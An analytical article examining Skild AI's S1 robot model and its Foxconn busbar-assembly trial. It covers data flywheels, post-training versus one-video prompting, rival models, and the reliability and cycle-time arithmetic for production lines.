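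ABB has been building its own tools. In October it added the AI Robot Trainer to its camera system for robots, so that customers can train vision models without AI specialists, according to American Machinist's *Training, Deploying, Optimizing AI-Powered Robotics* (2026). The same month, ABB showed its GoFa cobot learning a job from one human demonstration at an industrial fair in China, according to ABB Robotics' *ABB机器人亮相2026工博会，展示模仿学习、视觉与智能体AI前瞻技术* (2026). That closely resembles what Skild advertises for S1, but ABB didn't name the model's maker in the release's opening summary.

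Partnerships between robot companies often take more than nine months to produce anything a customer can buy, so this record doesn't mean the work has stopped. It does show that Skild has no special status with either manufacturer. When ABB Robotics announced a white paper with Nvidia, it promised customers an "open and flexible AI ecosystem" in which they could choose the most suitable models. Offering a choice of models helps a robot maker sell arms and keeps it from depending on one supplier. SoftBank, which has invested in Skild and agreed to buy ABB's robotics business, might want the two to work more closely if the purchase goes through.

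Both manufacturers also want the data. Universal Robots and Scale AI describe the AI Trainer as part of their "robotics data flywheel", and in March they promised to release a large set of industrial recordings later in 2026. Skild could train on that release, but so could its competitors. ABB similarly plans to improve its simulations with data from working robots. Skild may therefore have to share the data from any of these arms that run its model, or do without it.

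### Would the data flywheel work?

The flywheel is central to Skild's plans, and Gupta told The Next Web that whoever leads in deployment will also lead in data. The usual objection is that a factory robot repeats one job, so after it has driven a hundred thousand screws into the same tray, recordings of the next hundred thousand contain almost nothing new.

Skild AI accepts much of this. In its September post, it gives the example of a robot that already opens a certain bottle cap reliably and would gain little from thousands more recordings of the same motion. But it argues that the data can still be valuable to a different model. Skild would install its general model at many sites, let each copy specialize in its own job, and then train the general model on data from all of them. The founders compare this to sending their high-school selves to do separate PhDs in chemistry, physics and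 mathematics, and then giving all that knowledge back to the original student. The next robot would start from a better general model and need less training.

The reply is reasonable, but it depends on several things, the first of which is customers' permission. Nvidia says experience from deployments can inform the general model "where customer agreements permit". A camera above a Blackwell tray records the inside of an unreleased or recently released product, as well as the hands of anyone who reaches in. Nvidia owns part of Skild and may not mind. Other manufacturers could be harder to persuade, especially if a competitor might later use the improved model. Skild hasn't disclosed how many of its 60 customers share their data.

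The jobs also have to differ in useful ways. Skild's customers use robots for a wide range of work, but a robot patrolling a car park provides no data on seating a screw. For precise assembly, Skild would need data from many sites that assemble different parts. Apart from Houston, the only such job it has named is work on Sumitomo's wire harnesses, and it had not yet deployed robots for that in September.

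Failures are the most valuable recordings and the hardest to collect properly. If a robot assembles 300 trays a day and fails on one in a hundred, it records 297 similar successes and three failures. If a worker reaches in and straightens the screw, the recording shows how to fix the problem with a human hand but not with a gripper. Skild would get more from the failure if an operator corrected it by teleoperating the robot's arms, but that takes longer, and managers trying to meet a daily production target may not want to wait. Failures also become rarer as the model improves, so the robots record less of the most valuable data.

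Finally, somebody has to check the recordings, because Skild has warned that training on noisy data can do harm. By Skild's own ratio, every dollar spent collecting data is followed by three dollars of later costs, so deployment data isn't free even though the customer's robot is working anyway.

The amount of data is less of an obstacle. Two hundred robots working eight hours a day for 200 days would record 320,000 hours, more than three times the largest training set in the S1 experiments. Skild may well have that much already. If so, more robots doing the same jobs would add little, and ABB and Universal Robots would be valuable mainly for their access to unusual jobs in small factories.

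Some published results support part of Skild's reasoning, that experience from one place can help in another. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5 did better on a robot's new tasks when its training included data from other robots, and OmniAct improved as its training covered more robot arms. But researchers chose that data for training, while a working robot records whatever work its customer needs done.

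Skild's own results are harder to interpret. According to Crow, Gupta said that S1 needed three hours of data, while the earlier model had needed three days. A working flywheel would produce that kind of improvement, but so would the new training method and the larger collection of video and simulation that came with S1. Skild has not separated these effects. To do so, it could train the general model with and without the data from customers' robots, then test both versions on a job that was in neither one's training data. The September post has a diagram of the flywheel but no such comparison.

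Houston alone would be a narrow source of training data, with one job and perhaps one pair of robot arms, though its recordings could be useful when Foxconn changes to a new tray. Skild also has competition for those recordings. Docca reports that Foxconn is applying GR00T 2, the newest version of Nvidia's robot model, to automation in server manufacturing, so data from Foxconn's lines could improve that model instead.

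## How is the model taught a new factory task?

Skild has described two ways to teach its model a new job. For the busbar task in March 2026, it trained the model further on a small amount of data from that task. In August, it showed S1 one video of a task and did not change its weights. Gupta's remarks about Houston suggest that the factory robots still depend on task-specific data.

### Post-training on the busbar job

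The usual way to adapt a robot model is behaviour cloning, or learning by copying, which *How Many Demonstrations Does a VLA Need?* (2026) calls the default procedure. Somebody records the job many times. Each moment of a recording pairs an observation $o$, what the robot sensed, with an action $a$, what the operator made it do. The network receives $o$ and outputs an action of its own, and the training program adjusts the weights to bring that output closer to $a$. In its simplest form the aim is

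$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \pi_\theta(o)-a\rVert^2$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $\pi_\theta(o)$ is the action it outputs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all the recorded moments. Modern systems use more elaborate versions, because this one goes wrong when two different actions would both be right. If half the operators pass a cable on the left and half on the right, the average path runs straight into it. Skild hasn't said which version it used for the Foxconn job.

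Post-training starts from pre-trained weights, so the network only has to learn from the recordings what is specific to this job, such as which way round the bar goes and where the 16 holes are.

Skild says the data need not come from a real robot, so an engineer could prepare simulated recordings before a new tray reaches the factory, without taking a working station out of use. But simulation doesn't fully match reality, and this sim-to-real gap is worst for screws.

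Gupta's later figure of three days for the earlier model is the best clue to what Skild meant by a "small amount" of data. If that means three eight-hour days on one pair of arms, and one run of the job takes four minutes, the data would include at most 360 demonstrations.

A policy trained only on successful runs learns little about recovering from mistakes. A common remedy, called DAgger, is to let the robot work until it makes a mistake, have an operator take over and correct it, and add the correction to the training data. *RoboTTT*, by researchers at Nvidia, Stanford and the University of Texas at Austin, tested a refinement of this method on a robot assembling a toy car with a powered screwdriver. The team collected 100 recordings with corrections. For two models with long memories, training on the corrections alone raised the task score by 13 percent. The gain was 33 percent when the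 models also received the robot's mistakes as input but were still trained to copy only the corrections. The mistakes gave the models context for each correction. On a line where workers will sometimes have to rescue the robot, this method would get more training value from each rescue with little extra effort.

### Keeping its place in a long job

The Foxconn task runs for several minutes, and parts of it look alike. A screw that the robot has dropped into its hole but not tightened can look the same as a tightened one. When an arm covers half the tray, a camera can't show how many screws are underneath. A policy that reacts only to the current image may tighten the same screw twice or skip one.

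*RoboTTT* reports examples of this. Models with little or no memory confused similar stages of an assembly and made the wrong movement or skipped a stage. When the screwdriver missed the screw in the toy car's roof, they went on to the next stage as though the screw had gone in. The model with a long memory raised the arm, realigned it and tried again. It averaged 79 percent for task completion over three assembly tasks, compared with 42 percent for the Nvidia model it was built on, which uses only information from the current moment. The hardest task had ten stages and took five minutes. The long-memory model finished it in 2 of 10 trials, and none of the other models finished it.

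More memory doesn't always improve performance. Giving the Nvidia model one earlier image lowered its score on the toy car from 57 percent to 39.5 percent. A policy can learn false patterns from its own past, for instance that the next movement is usually the same as the last. But increasing the memory used in pre-training from about half a minute to over four minutes raised the average score from 43.9 percent to 71.5 percent.

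RoboTTT stores its history in an unusual place. The large model contains small networks whose weights $W$ keep changing while the robot works:

$$W_t = W_{t-1}-\eta\,\nabla_W\,\lVert f_{W_{t-1}}(k_t)-v_t\rVert^2$$

Here $k_t$ and $v_t$ are two summaries of what the robot has just sensed and done, $f_W$ is the small network, and $\eta$ sets the size of each change. At every step the small network gets slightly better at producing $v_t$ from $k_t$, so its weights build up a compressed record of the job so far, which the large model can query. Each step takes the same amount of computing however long the job has lasted, whereas a transformer that keeps its whole history gets slower. At the start of a new run the small networks return to their original weights and lose what they learned during the last one.

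Skild has said only that the Skild Brain uses "in-context memory". It hasn't published the length of that memory or how it works.

### Showing S1 a video

S1 takes a demonstration $d$ as an input alongside its observation $o$, so its action is $\pi_\theta(o,d)$. The model's parameters $\theta$ stay fixed, whereas post-training would change them. S1 pots a plant or makes coffee depending on the video in its prompt.

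Skild AI trains S1 to use such a prompt from the start. In pre-training, the company specifies each task only through a demonstration, with no written label. The demonstration may come from another scene, another camera angle or another body. S1 therefore can't just copy positions from the video, because a mug may be on the other side of the table, or the hand in the video may have five fingers when the robot's does not. To predict the right action, the model has to infer what the demonstrator was trying to do, which object in front of it corresponds to which object in the video, and how much of the task is already done.

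The model learns to use the video prompt only because its training data is varied. If every training scene with a kettle were about making tea, the model could ignore the video and make tea whenever a kettle appeared. When the same kitchen appears with forty different tasks, the model can identify the right one only from the video.

Skild has promised to give details of the training in later posts. For now, *RoboTTT* describes a smaller version of the idea more concretely. A robot builds electrical circuits from a kit that allows 80 arrangements, of which the researchers used 20 for training. For each of the 20, they filmed a person assembling the circuit by hand 5 to 20 times. They joined one of these videos to a robot recording of the same arrangement, and trained the model to predict actions only in the robot recording. The written instruction was always "assemble circuit", so the model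 had to get the arrangement from the video. Given one video of an arrangement outside the training set, the robot built the circuit correctly in 6 of 10 trials, compared with none for a model with a different kind of memory.

Skild's best-documented example is potting a plant. The plant, soil, a pot and a watering can arrived at its office at 8:54 one evening. Staff moved furniture and set up the scene until 9:16, when one of them began recording the job with a body-worn or head-worn camera. The recording was finished at 9:22, and the robot started work at 9:27. The 11 minutes that Skild advertises run from the start of the recording to the start of the robot's work, so they exclude the time the robot took to pot the plant. van Weelie (2026), in *Skild AI launches S1*, counts most of the setup within those 11 minutes, but by Skild's own timeline it came before them and took another 22.

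The other three long tasks were cooking pancakes, making pour-over coffee and assembling a kit. Skild says none of the four was in the training data. Pathak told Wessling that after the robot flipped a pancake, the company was "so paranoid" that it searched all its data for any kind of flipping and found none. Nobody can watch millions of hours of video, so Skild presumably searched labels or used an automatic search, and either could miss a few seconds of someone flipping an egg. Even so, the robot can flip a pancake after one video, which most robot models can't do.

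At Foxconn, a worker could wear a camera while working on one tray to record a video for the model. The video would show the order of the steps and where each part goes, but not how hard to press, and no ordinary video could convey a tolerance of 0.2 millimetres. The model can use the video to work out what to do, but the skill to do it has to be in its weights already.

S1 also aims for the result shown in the video rather than copying the demonstrator's exact movements. In one of Skild's tests, the prompt showed a watering can, but the robot had only a cup of water, so it used the cup. In another, the demonstrator dropped an egg too early and made a mess, and the robot did the same step in a controlled way. A household robot needs this flexibility. In a factory it can help or cause problems, because a manufacturer may have good reasons for a fixed tightening order or a particular screw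 and would not want the robot to find a substitute.

### The comparison with written instructions

Skild compared video prompts with written instructions in two otherwise identical models, using training sets that ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 hours. Both models had the same amount of computing, and Skild scored them by the share of steps the robots got right. The test tasks lasted four to eight minutes, according to *Skild AI S1* (Kira, 2026), a post on the blog of the software company eesel.

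| Tasks | Hours of pre-training | Written instruction | One video |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the training data | 1,000 | 53% | 43% |
| In the training data | 100,000 | 89% | 96% |
| New | 100,000 | 9% | 66% |

The figures of 89 and 96 percent come from Kira. Skild wrote only that the gain on familiar tasks was moderate, which is consistent with those figures.

With little data, written instructions worked better than video. Skild says this is because a sentence describes the task in a few words, while a video contains thousands of details, and a model with few examples can learn to rely on the wrong ones. A company with few recordings of its own would therefore be sensible to use written instructions.

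After a hundredfold increase in data, the type of prompt hardly mattered on familiar tasks, but on new ones written instructions fell behind video, reaching only 9 percent. Skild AI gives two reasons. A phrase like "flip the pancake" doesn't help a model that has never connected those words with a movement, and a long new task may have no short description, while a video shows every step. The second reason would be weaker if the model received a separate instruction for each step, as in an assembly manual. Skild doesn't say how detailed its written instructions were.

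Skild then post-trained the model with written instructions on between 1 and 2,000 teleoperated demonstrations of the new tasks, to see how many it would need to match the result from a single video. Skild estimated that it needed about 380, based on the measurements on either side. With 2,000 demonstrations, the model reached 86 percent, well above the single-video result. At Nvidia's rate of 50 to 100 hours for 380 demonstrations, 2,000 would take roughly 260 to 530 hours.

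Several months of one person's work gained 20 percentage points over five minutes of filming. The video is clearly the better choice for a café that changes its menu every week, but the months of work may be justified for a factory that will repeat one job many thousands of times. Skild didn't post-train S1 in this experiment, so it didn't test the combination a factory would probably want, a video prompt with a few hours of data. In *Skild’s S1 aims to cut robot training time with a single video*, Mossalgue suggests showing the task once, seeing where the robot fails, and then collecting data for those steps.

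### Moving and swapping the objects

A second set of tests used a familiar task and varied the scene across five levels. At level 1, everything was in the same place as in the training data. At level 2, Skild shifted all the objects by 15 centimetres and turned them by 30 degrees, and at level 3 by 30 centimetres and 45 degrees. At level 4, it replaced them with different objects that have the same use, and raised or lowered them by about 15 centimetres. At level 5, the layout forced the robot to do half of its actions with the other arm.

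Both models handled small shifts. The model given written instructions began to fail when the scene required new movements, and at level 5 its success rate dropped up to three times as much as the rate of the model given the video. Skild also kept the training conditions fixed and varied only how much the robot's scene differed from the one in the video. S1 handled moved and substituted objects, and performed much worse only at level 5, when the video showed the wrong arm doing the work.

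A new tray design would be roughly level 4, with different parts serving the same purposes. That is encouraging for Skild's argument about product changes. But the tests measured whether the model could adjust to displacements of many centimetres, whereas a Foxconn tray in its fixture might be off by a millimetre. The difficulty there is finishing the movement accurately, which these tests weren't designed to measure.

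### How much weight the results can bear

All of these numbers come from Skild's internal benchmarks. Van Weelie notes that they lack a technical report, the number of trials, error bars, the size of the model, the robots used and any comparison with another company's model. Skild has not released the weights either, so nobody outside the company can repeat the tests.

The 66 percent is an average over steps. Whenever the robot failed a step, a person corrected the problem so that the robot could try the next one. This is a reasonable way to grade every step of a long task, but, as Mossalgue points out, it doesn't measure how often S1 finishes a whole job unaided. NVIDIA wrote that the robot succeeded about 66 percent of the time "at each step", but many summaries left out those words.

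The comparison between the two prompts is more reliable than either score alone. Any flaws in the benchmark applied to both models, and a 57-point gap is hard to explain by a favorable choice of tasks. The gap is good evidence that video works better than written instructions for new tasks at this scale, though it gives little evidence of how S1 would perform at any particular site.

### Rival models that learn from one example

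Similar results from Generalist AI, whose model Universal Robots has been demonstrating, make Skild's claim more believable but less special. *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, published in August 2026, reports that GEN-1.5 succeeded 59 percent of the time on ten short tasks, such as twisting the lid off a jar or taking money out of a wallet, after a single demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds.

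Prompts for Generalist's model usually contain more than S1's, because a person records them with a pair of hand-held grippers and the model gets the movements as well as the pictures. Generalist also reports some cases in which the robot copied a person's bare hands. The model's memory is only 30 seconds long and has to hold both the demonstration and the current attempt, so a video of the whole busbar job wouldn't fit. Generalist has put two short demonstrations in one prompt, one of unzipping a pouch and one of taking money from it, and the model joined them with movements that neither contained. An engineer might one day put the Foxconn job together from short clips in this way, but that job has 19 operations and Generalist's example joined only two clips.

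Skild AI wrote that competing work mostly covers tasks that are short or already in the training data. That is a fair description of both rivals, since GEN-1.5's tasks last seconds and the circuits in RoboTTT were new arrangements of a job the model had trained on. Nobody else appears to have shown a robot following one video to do an unfamiliar ten-minute job.

Skild designed S1 to learn from prompts, but Generalist AI says GEN-1.5 acquired the same ability from more than eight months of ordinary pre-training, though the company did nothing to encourage it. If any model with enough data develops the ability without special training, Skild's method may give it a head start of a year or so rather than a lasting advantage.

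GEN-1.5 also shows that a well-prepared model may need little post-training. GEN-1.5's success rate rose from 59 to 83 percent after its weights were adjusted in ten rounds, using about 50 demonstrations of each task (five minutes of data in all). Earlier robot models typically took tens of thousands of rounds. The ten rounds changed the weights by less than 0.15 percent, which suggests that they mostly brought out skills the model already had.

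*What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026) reached a similar conclusion. A general model post-trained on one demonstration got roughly the right behaviour, but it controlled the robot reliably only after the robot had also practised the task. The demonstration was not enough without the pre-training, either. Policies given ordinary image features or the exact state of the scene failed to learn the task. One demonstration can evidently teach a capable model most of a simple job, but a production line also needs the job done reliably.

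### What Gupta's three hours mean

Gupta's remarks about Houston, as Crow reported them, are somewhat unclear about how accurate S1 was with three hours of data. Gupta said Skild was "able to do it" with that much, which seems to mean matching the earlier model's 95 percent accuracy. The 98.9 percent Gupta then mentioned may have taken more data.

Three hours is enough for about 45 runs of a four-minute job. That is very little by the usual standards, since Skild AI itself says a moderately complex task needs tens to hundreds of hours. RoboTTT used five hours of data, about 60 runs, for a ten-stage assembly, and its robot completed the assembly in two of ten trials. The jobs and the measures differ, so the two results can't be compared directly, but the Houston figure is impressive if it holds.

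Skild most likely post-trained S1 on the three hours of data, much as it had post-trained the earlier model in March, so the busbar job isn't evidence that S1 can learn a task from one video. A single video of the job would be four minutes long, and S1's headline method uses no further data. Nvidia's account makes the two methods easy to confuse. Nvidia praises S1 for letting operators demonstrate tasks "without requiring a new dataset", then immediately says that the work is in action on the factory floor. But when Nvidia describes the busbar job, it names the Skild Brain and doesn't mention a video prompt.

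### What pre-training is for

When Skild AI launched S1, it argued that once a company has collected enough data on a task, a policy trained from scratch can match the best performance of a post-trained foundation model. If so, pre-training does not improve final performance with that much data. Skild concludes that the main purpose of pre-training, "if not the only one", is to let a model learn from its prompt.

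For the premise, it cites *FACTR 2* (Oh, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which Pathak co-authored. The paper doesn't test this premise. Its policies used a ready-made network to process images but learned their actions from scratch, from 250 demonstrations of each of five tasks. *FACTR 2* compared different ways of using force data and didn't include a post-trained foundation model. It does show that a policy without robot pre-training can do fairly delicate work. The best versions completed 93 percent of the stages in fitting pulleys onto pegs and scored about 83 percent on screwing on a cap.

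Oh and colleagues raised a robot's progress on a belt-fitting task from 43 to 77 percent, with no new recordings, by training it five times as often on the second before each contact. They found those moments by estimating contact forces from the current in the arms' motors, so they didn't need force sensors. The finding is also useful for teaching a robot to drive screws, and Yue and colleagues improved screw-tightening in much the same way. How a company uses its three hours of data may matter as much as whether it has three hours or six.

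*StarVLA-α* (2026) better supports Skild's premise. It fine-tuned a model trained on images and text directly on the target tasks. With enough task data, the model came close to the best result on two sets of tests. Training it first on a large collection of robot recordings didn't reliably help, and recordings from unrelated settings sometimes made it worse. But the model wasn't trained from scratch, and Skild has compared its starting point, a vision-language model, to a Potemkin village.

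Several other studies found a clear benefit from pre-training:

- *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* (2026) compared policies for four precise jobs, among them putting the cap on a pen and unscrewing a bottle. On every one, a policy pre-trained on 7,000 hours beat one pre-trained on 3,500, which beat one trained from scratch.
- *EgoScale* (2026) pre-trained on video of people and improved average task completion by more than 55 percent over training from scratch, which supports Skild's heavy use of such video.
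- *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), from the Toyota Research Institute, used blind, randomised trials, a rarity in robotics. Pre-training on many tasks made policies more robust, and they learned complex new tasks from a fraction of the data.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. Pre-training helps most when task data is scarce or conditions vary, and it helps less as task data grows. Skild is probably right that pre-training adds little when task data is plentiful, but probably wrong to suggest that it is useful only for video prompting. In Gupta's own example, the data needed for the busbar job fell from three days to three hours. If better pre-training caused that drop, it helped a great deal in ordinary post-training, without a video prompt.

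The argument also implies that Foxconn could do without the Skild Brain if it kept assembling the same tray. After a year of recording every run, it would have hundreds of hours of data on that job, which by Skild's reasoning would be enough to train its own policy from scratch. Skild's model would be worth paying for mainly in the first days after each design change, when there is almost no data to train on.

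## Is it reliable and fast enough for a production line?

The model is probably not yet reliable and fast enough for a production line. Skild's best figure for Houston is 98.9 percent accuracy, or 11 failures in a thousand, while Nvidia's target for what looks like the same job is 99.5 percent, or 5 in a thousand. The gap could be much wider, because Skild may have counted single operations rather than finished assemblies. Skild has given no speed for the job.

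Skild's only figures for Houston come from Gupta's remarks in September 2026, reported by Crow. Gupta said the earlier model reached a 95 percent success rate after three days of data collection. S1 needed three hours of data, he said, and "today we're getting 98.9%". He didn't say what counted as a success (a screw, a step or a whole assembly), how many attempts the figure covered, or how long each attempt took.

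### Two readings of 98.9 percent

The job has 19 operations. Suppose first that the figures describe single operations. If each one succeeds with probability $p$, and a failure in one makes a failure in the next neither more nor less likely, the whole job succeeds with probability

$$P=p^{19}$$

With $p=0.95$ this comes to about 38 percent, and with $p=0.989$ to about 81 percent. If the figures describe whole assemblies instead, 98.9 percent means that 11 assemblies in 1,000 fail. The table shows both readings for a station that builds 300 trays a day.

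| Gupta's figure | What it counts | Assemblies that succeed | Failed trays a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% (earlier model) | Single operations | 38% | 187 |
| 95% (earlier model) | Whole assemblies | 95% | 15 |
| 98.9% (S1) | Single operations | 81% | 57 |
| 98.9% (S1) | Whole assemblies | 98.9% | 3 |

A worker at a neighbouring bench could walk over and fix three failures a day, but somebody would have to stay close to the robot if there were 57.

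The second reading also implies a far more reliable robot. To finish 98.9 percent of whole assemblies, it would have to get each operation right about 99.94 percent of the time. That is roughly one failure in 1,700 operations, compared with one in 91 on the first reading.

The success rate seems more likely to be for whole assemblies than for single steps. Nvidia's October results, as ServerNews summarised them, give a single success rate of just over 95 percent for installing the busbar, screws included. That would match the earlier model's score if both companies were measuring the same thing. And if S1 still failed on almost one tray in five, the factory would have been a rather odd choice as Gupta's best example of testing with customers. But Skild scored S1 by the step in its August study, so the rate could still be per step.

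Even under the more favorable interpretation, S1 would fail more than twice as often as Nvidia's target allows. Under the less favorable interpretation, the robot would need to improve from one failure in 91 operations to one in about 3,800.

The formula is only a rough guide, because failures in a real tray are rarely independent. A bent bar might spoil six holes at once, and the same number of failed screws would then fall on fewer trays. If the failures clustered heavily, the share of good assemblies could be well above 81 percent. Uneven difficulty across operations lowers that share, though only slightly here. If 18 operations never failed and a single awkward one accounted for all the failures, the average success rate per operation could still be 98.9 percent, but only 79 percent of assemblies would succeed.

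### The same arithmetic for an unfamiliar task

S1's 66 percent success rate on new tasks is explicitly a rate per step, so the rate for a whole job would be much lower. A ten-step job would succeed 1.6 percent of the time, and a 19-step job about once in 2,700 attempts. At the 86 percent rate that Skild reached with written instructions and 2,000 demonstrations, a 19-step job would succeed about 6 percent of the time.

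These results are too pessimistic to take literally. Skild has shown S1 finishing tasks with dozens of steps, which would be almost impossible if the robot had only one try at each step and a 66 percent chance of success. The tasks in the videos may have been easier than the benchmark average, or the robot may have recovered from many of its mistakes.

The score is also a poor fit for the formula because people stepped in after failures. A person who puts a dropped part back gives the robot a cleaner start on the next step than it would have had alone. The safest conclusion is that one video doesn't bring S1 anywhere near factory reliability on an unfamiliar task. Skild AI more or less accepts this, since its September post allows for further training where a customer needs "production-level speed and reliability".

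An older Skild figure also has unclear units. NVIDIA says in a customer case study that Skild's humanoids in Pittsburgh reached "60%–80% task performance" within hours of data collection. That could mean the share of tasks completed, the share of each task completed, or performance relative to a person.

### What a second try is worth

A robot that notices a failure and tries again can do far better than the formula suggests. If it gets one extra attempt at each operation, and the second attempt is as likely to work as the first, an operation fails only when both attempts do:

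$$P=\bigl(1-(1-p)^2\bigr)^{19}$$

At a success rate of 98.9 percent per operation, the chance of two failures in a row is about 0.012 percent. Allowing one retry per operation would therefore raise the share of successful assemblies from 81 to about 99.8 percent, which would beat Nvidia's target. With the earlier model's 95 percent success rate per operation, one retry would raise the share from 38 to 95 percent.

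This is why recovery matters so much to Skild's case, and perhaps why the company mentions it so often. Skild AI reports that when S1 fails, it "often tries again rather than blindly proceeding", though the company doesn't say how often. But if Gupta's 98.9 percent already includes second attempts, the benefit of retrying shouldn't be counted again.

The calculation also assumes that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, which is often untrue in screwdriving. If the bit has stripped the head of a screw, it will slip again. A cross-threaded hole stays damaged. If glare on the busbar makes the robot misjudge the hole by a third of a millimetre, it will probably cause the same error a few seconds later. If half of all failures have causes that persist like this, one retry per operation raises the success rate from 81 percent to only 90. If one failure in ten does, the rate rises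 to just under 98 percent, still short of the target.

A robot can improve its chances by changing something before it tries again, such as taking a new screw or looking at the hole from another angle. Neuromeka's motor station did a simple version of this when it pulled back a few millimetres from a stuck cable. If a thread is ruined, the robot should stop and call someone.

Detecting failures matters just as much. If the robot misses one failure in ten, the share of good assemblies is again just under 98 percent, but this time the bad trays move on to the next station looking finished. A screwdriver's torque and angle readings should catch most bad screws, but they won't show that the bar is the wrong way round or that a limit block is still in the tray.

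Nvidia's suppliers already use cameras for that sort of check on work done by people. Instrumental sells inspection technology, and its *NVIDIA Case Study* describes a system that looks for faults such as badly routed or unsecured cables, so that workers can fix the tray on the line. A tray that then passes its first functional test doesn't have to be taken apart and tested again. The same cameras could check a robot's work. A failure caught at the bench might take a minute to fix, but a loose busbar screw that nobody notices could overheat in a customer's data centre.

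Factories track this with first-pass yield, the share of units that come through without repair. Small gains are evidently worth paying for. NVIDIA says that DeepHow's software, which follows workers' movements as they assemble GB300 boards at Foxconn, helped raise first-pass yield by 3 percent. It is unclear whether that means 3 percentage points or a relative improvement of 3 percent. Either way, a robot that fails 5 percent of the time at one station could cancel out the gain.

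### One good video

Skild openly acknowledges that a demonstration video proves little. In its September post, the company wrote that a successful clip looks the same whether the robot succeeds 5, 10 or 99 percent of the time, because the people filming can "just keep shooting until it works". A robot that succeeds one time in ten has about a 96 percent chance of producing at least one good take in 30 attempts. If it succeeds one time in twenty, the chance is still about 79 percent.

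Skild says that the last 5 percent of performance takes far more effort than the first 95 percent. In its own example, the model took a week to cook its first egg, then two more months to do it reliably with different eggs and in different setups. Skild also worries that if managers celebrate impressive clips of a robot that works half the time, engineers will have little reason to work on the failures.

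This is sensible and applies to Skild's own material. The March video of the Foxconn task shows one run, with no count of failed runs. Even if the earlier model succeeded at only 38 percent of assemblies, the lower reading of Gupta's figure, Skild would have needed fewer than three attempts on average to film a success. The S1 videos of pancakes and potted plants have the same limitation.

### How many runs would be enough?

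Suppose a robot completes $n$ runs in a row without a failure. If its true success rate were $p$, the chance of such a streak would be $p^n$. Statisticians usually call a claim supported "at 95 percent confidence" when the result would have had a chance of 5 percent or less if the claim were false. So the number of perfect runs needed to support a success rate of at least $p$ is

$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln p}$$

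For high success rates, this is close to 3 divided by the failure rate (the rule of three). The last column below uses the 160 seconds per run that ServerNews reported for Nvidia's busbar tests.

| Success rate to support | Runs needed without a failure | Time at 160 seconds a run |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 59 | 2.6 hours |
| 99% | 299 | 13 hours |
| 99.5% | 598 | 27 hours |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 133 hours |

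A single successful run is only enough evidence to claim a success rate of at least 5 percent, even if nobody filmed any other attempts. This gives a statistical basis for Skild's complaint about videos.

Verifying Nvidia's 99.5 percent target would take 598 runs without a failure, or about four eight-hour working days. One failure would raise the requirement to about 950 runs. A robot that only just meets the target would have about a 5 percent chance of passing the 598-run test, so in practice the robot has to be much better than the target or the test has to be much longer.

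Those figures hold only if the runs resemble the work to come. Three hundred runs over two days, with one tray and one batch of screws, could miss a fault that appears only with the next batch of bars. The same number of runs spread over a month, with different shifts, operators and deliveries of parts, would be much better evidence.

If Gupta's 98.9 percent is a simple share of successes, rounded to one decimal place, the smallest test that could produce it is 86 successes in 87 attempts. That result would be compatible with a true success rate as low as about 94.7 percent, so it couldn't firmly establish that S1 was better than a model with a true rate of 95 percent. With 989 successes in 1,000 attempts, the true rate would almost certainly be above 98 percent, and the improvement would be beyond reasonable doubt.

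Skild probably has enough data to settle this. At 160 seconds a run, one pair of arms could complete 1,000 runs in about six working days. If S1 has been on trial in Houston for at least a couple of weeks, the company could publish the number of runs, how many times a person stepped in and the distribution of completion times without revealing how the model works.

### The slowest station

On a production line, each unit moves from station to station, and every station has about the same amount of time, called the cycle time, to finish its part. Skild gives the example of a line with ten stations, five run by robots and five by people. The line can't produce units faster than its slowest station finishes them. Skild concludes that a robot that is 99.9 percent accurate but ten times too slow is "not deployable".

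In Nvidia's tests, the robot took 160 seconds to install the busbar, against a target of 124. Suppose the other nine stations each finish in 124 seconds. If the robot met its target, the line would make 29 trays an hour. At 160 seconds, the other stations sit idle for 36 seconds per tray and the line makes only 22 or 23 an hour, a loss of more than a fifth even when the robot makes no mistakes. If the robot took ten times the target, or nearly 21 minutes a tray, output would fall to about three an hour.

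The robot was much further from its target with the connectors. ServerNews reports that it took an average of 40 seconds per cable and succeeded 90 to 95 percent of the time. The target was 18 seconds per cable (72 seconds for all four), less than half the time the robot took. If the success rate applies to each cable separately and the failures are independent, all four would go in correctly only 66 to 81 percent of the time. With the busbar's 95 percent success rate factored in, between 62 and 77 percent of trays would need no help with either job.

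The busbar time of 160 seconds for a bar and 16 screws isn't bad for a robot. The conventionally programmed arm that Grambow and colleagues studied took about 17 seconds to fetch, insert and tighten one screw. At that rate, 16 screws would take more than four and a half minutes. The comparison is loose because that arm's screws went into a vehicle battery housing, where the distances are probably longer, but it suggests that the learned robot is not slow in general. A station with an automatic screw feeder, or with two screwdrivers working at once, might close much of the gap without any change to the model.

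Speed and accuracy also have to be measured in the same runs, because a robot that approaches each hole slowly has more time to correct its aim, so a company can usually improve one number by worsening the other. The most serious omission in Gupta's figures is that they don't report both from the same runs. Accuracy of 98.9% in two minutes would be close to what Nvidia wants, but the same accuracy in ten minutes would be of little use on a moving line.

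Retries take time too. If the robot fails 1.1 percent of operations, it will need at least one retry on about 19 percent of trays. If each retry adds ten seconds, the average time per tray rises by only about two seconds, but about one tray in five arrives late. If the robot succeeded at only 95 percent of operations, it would need almost one retry per tray. Factories can absorb irregular delays by keeping a few finished trays between stations, but this buffer soon runs out if the robot is slower on average than the stations around it.

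Skild's rule has exceptions. Two robots that each take 160 seconds per tray can together finish one every 80 seconds, if the factory has the space and is willing to pay for both. A robot away from the main line can also make up for low speed by working longer hours. In 20 hours at 160 seconds a tray, it would finish 450 trays, while a person taking 120 seconds would finish 240 in an eight-hour shift. This arrangement might suit the test trays in Nvidia's account, which Foxconn makes in small volumes. A slow but dependable robot could be useful there well before it was fit for a line that makes server racks.

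### How this compares with other robots

The closest comparison in a factory is Neuromeka's motor station, where 322 of 324 cable operations (99.4 percent) succeeded in about five hours. By the same statistics as above, this supports a true success rate of at least 98 percent. If each of a motor's three cables counted as one operation, the station processed 108 motors at a little under three minutes each, and at least 106 came out right. The company's own researchers measured this, but they published the counts, so readers can judge how strong the evidence is. Five hours is too short to show how a worn tool or a bad batch of cables would affect the results.

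| Robot or model | Job | Success rate | Time | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
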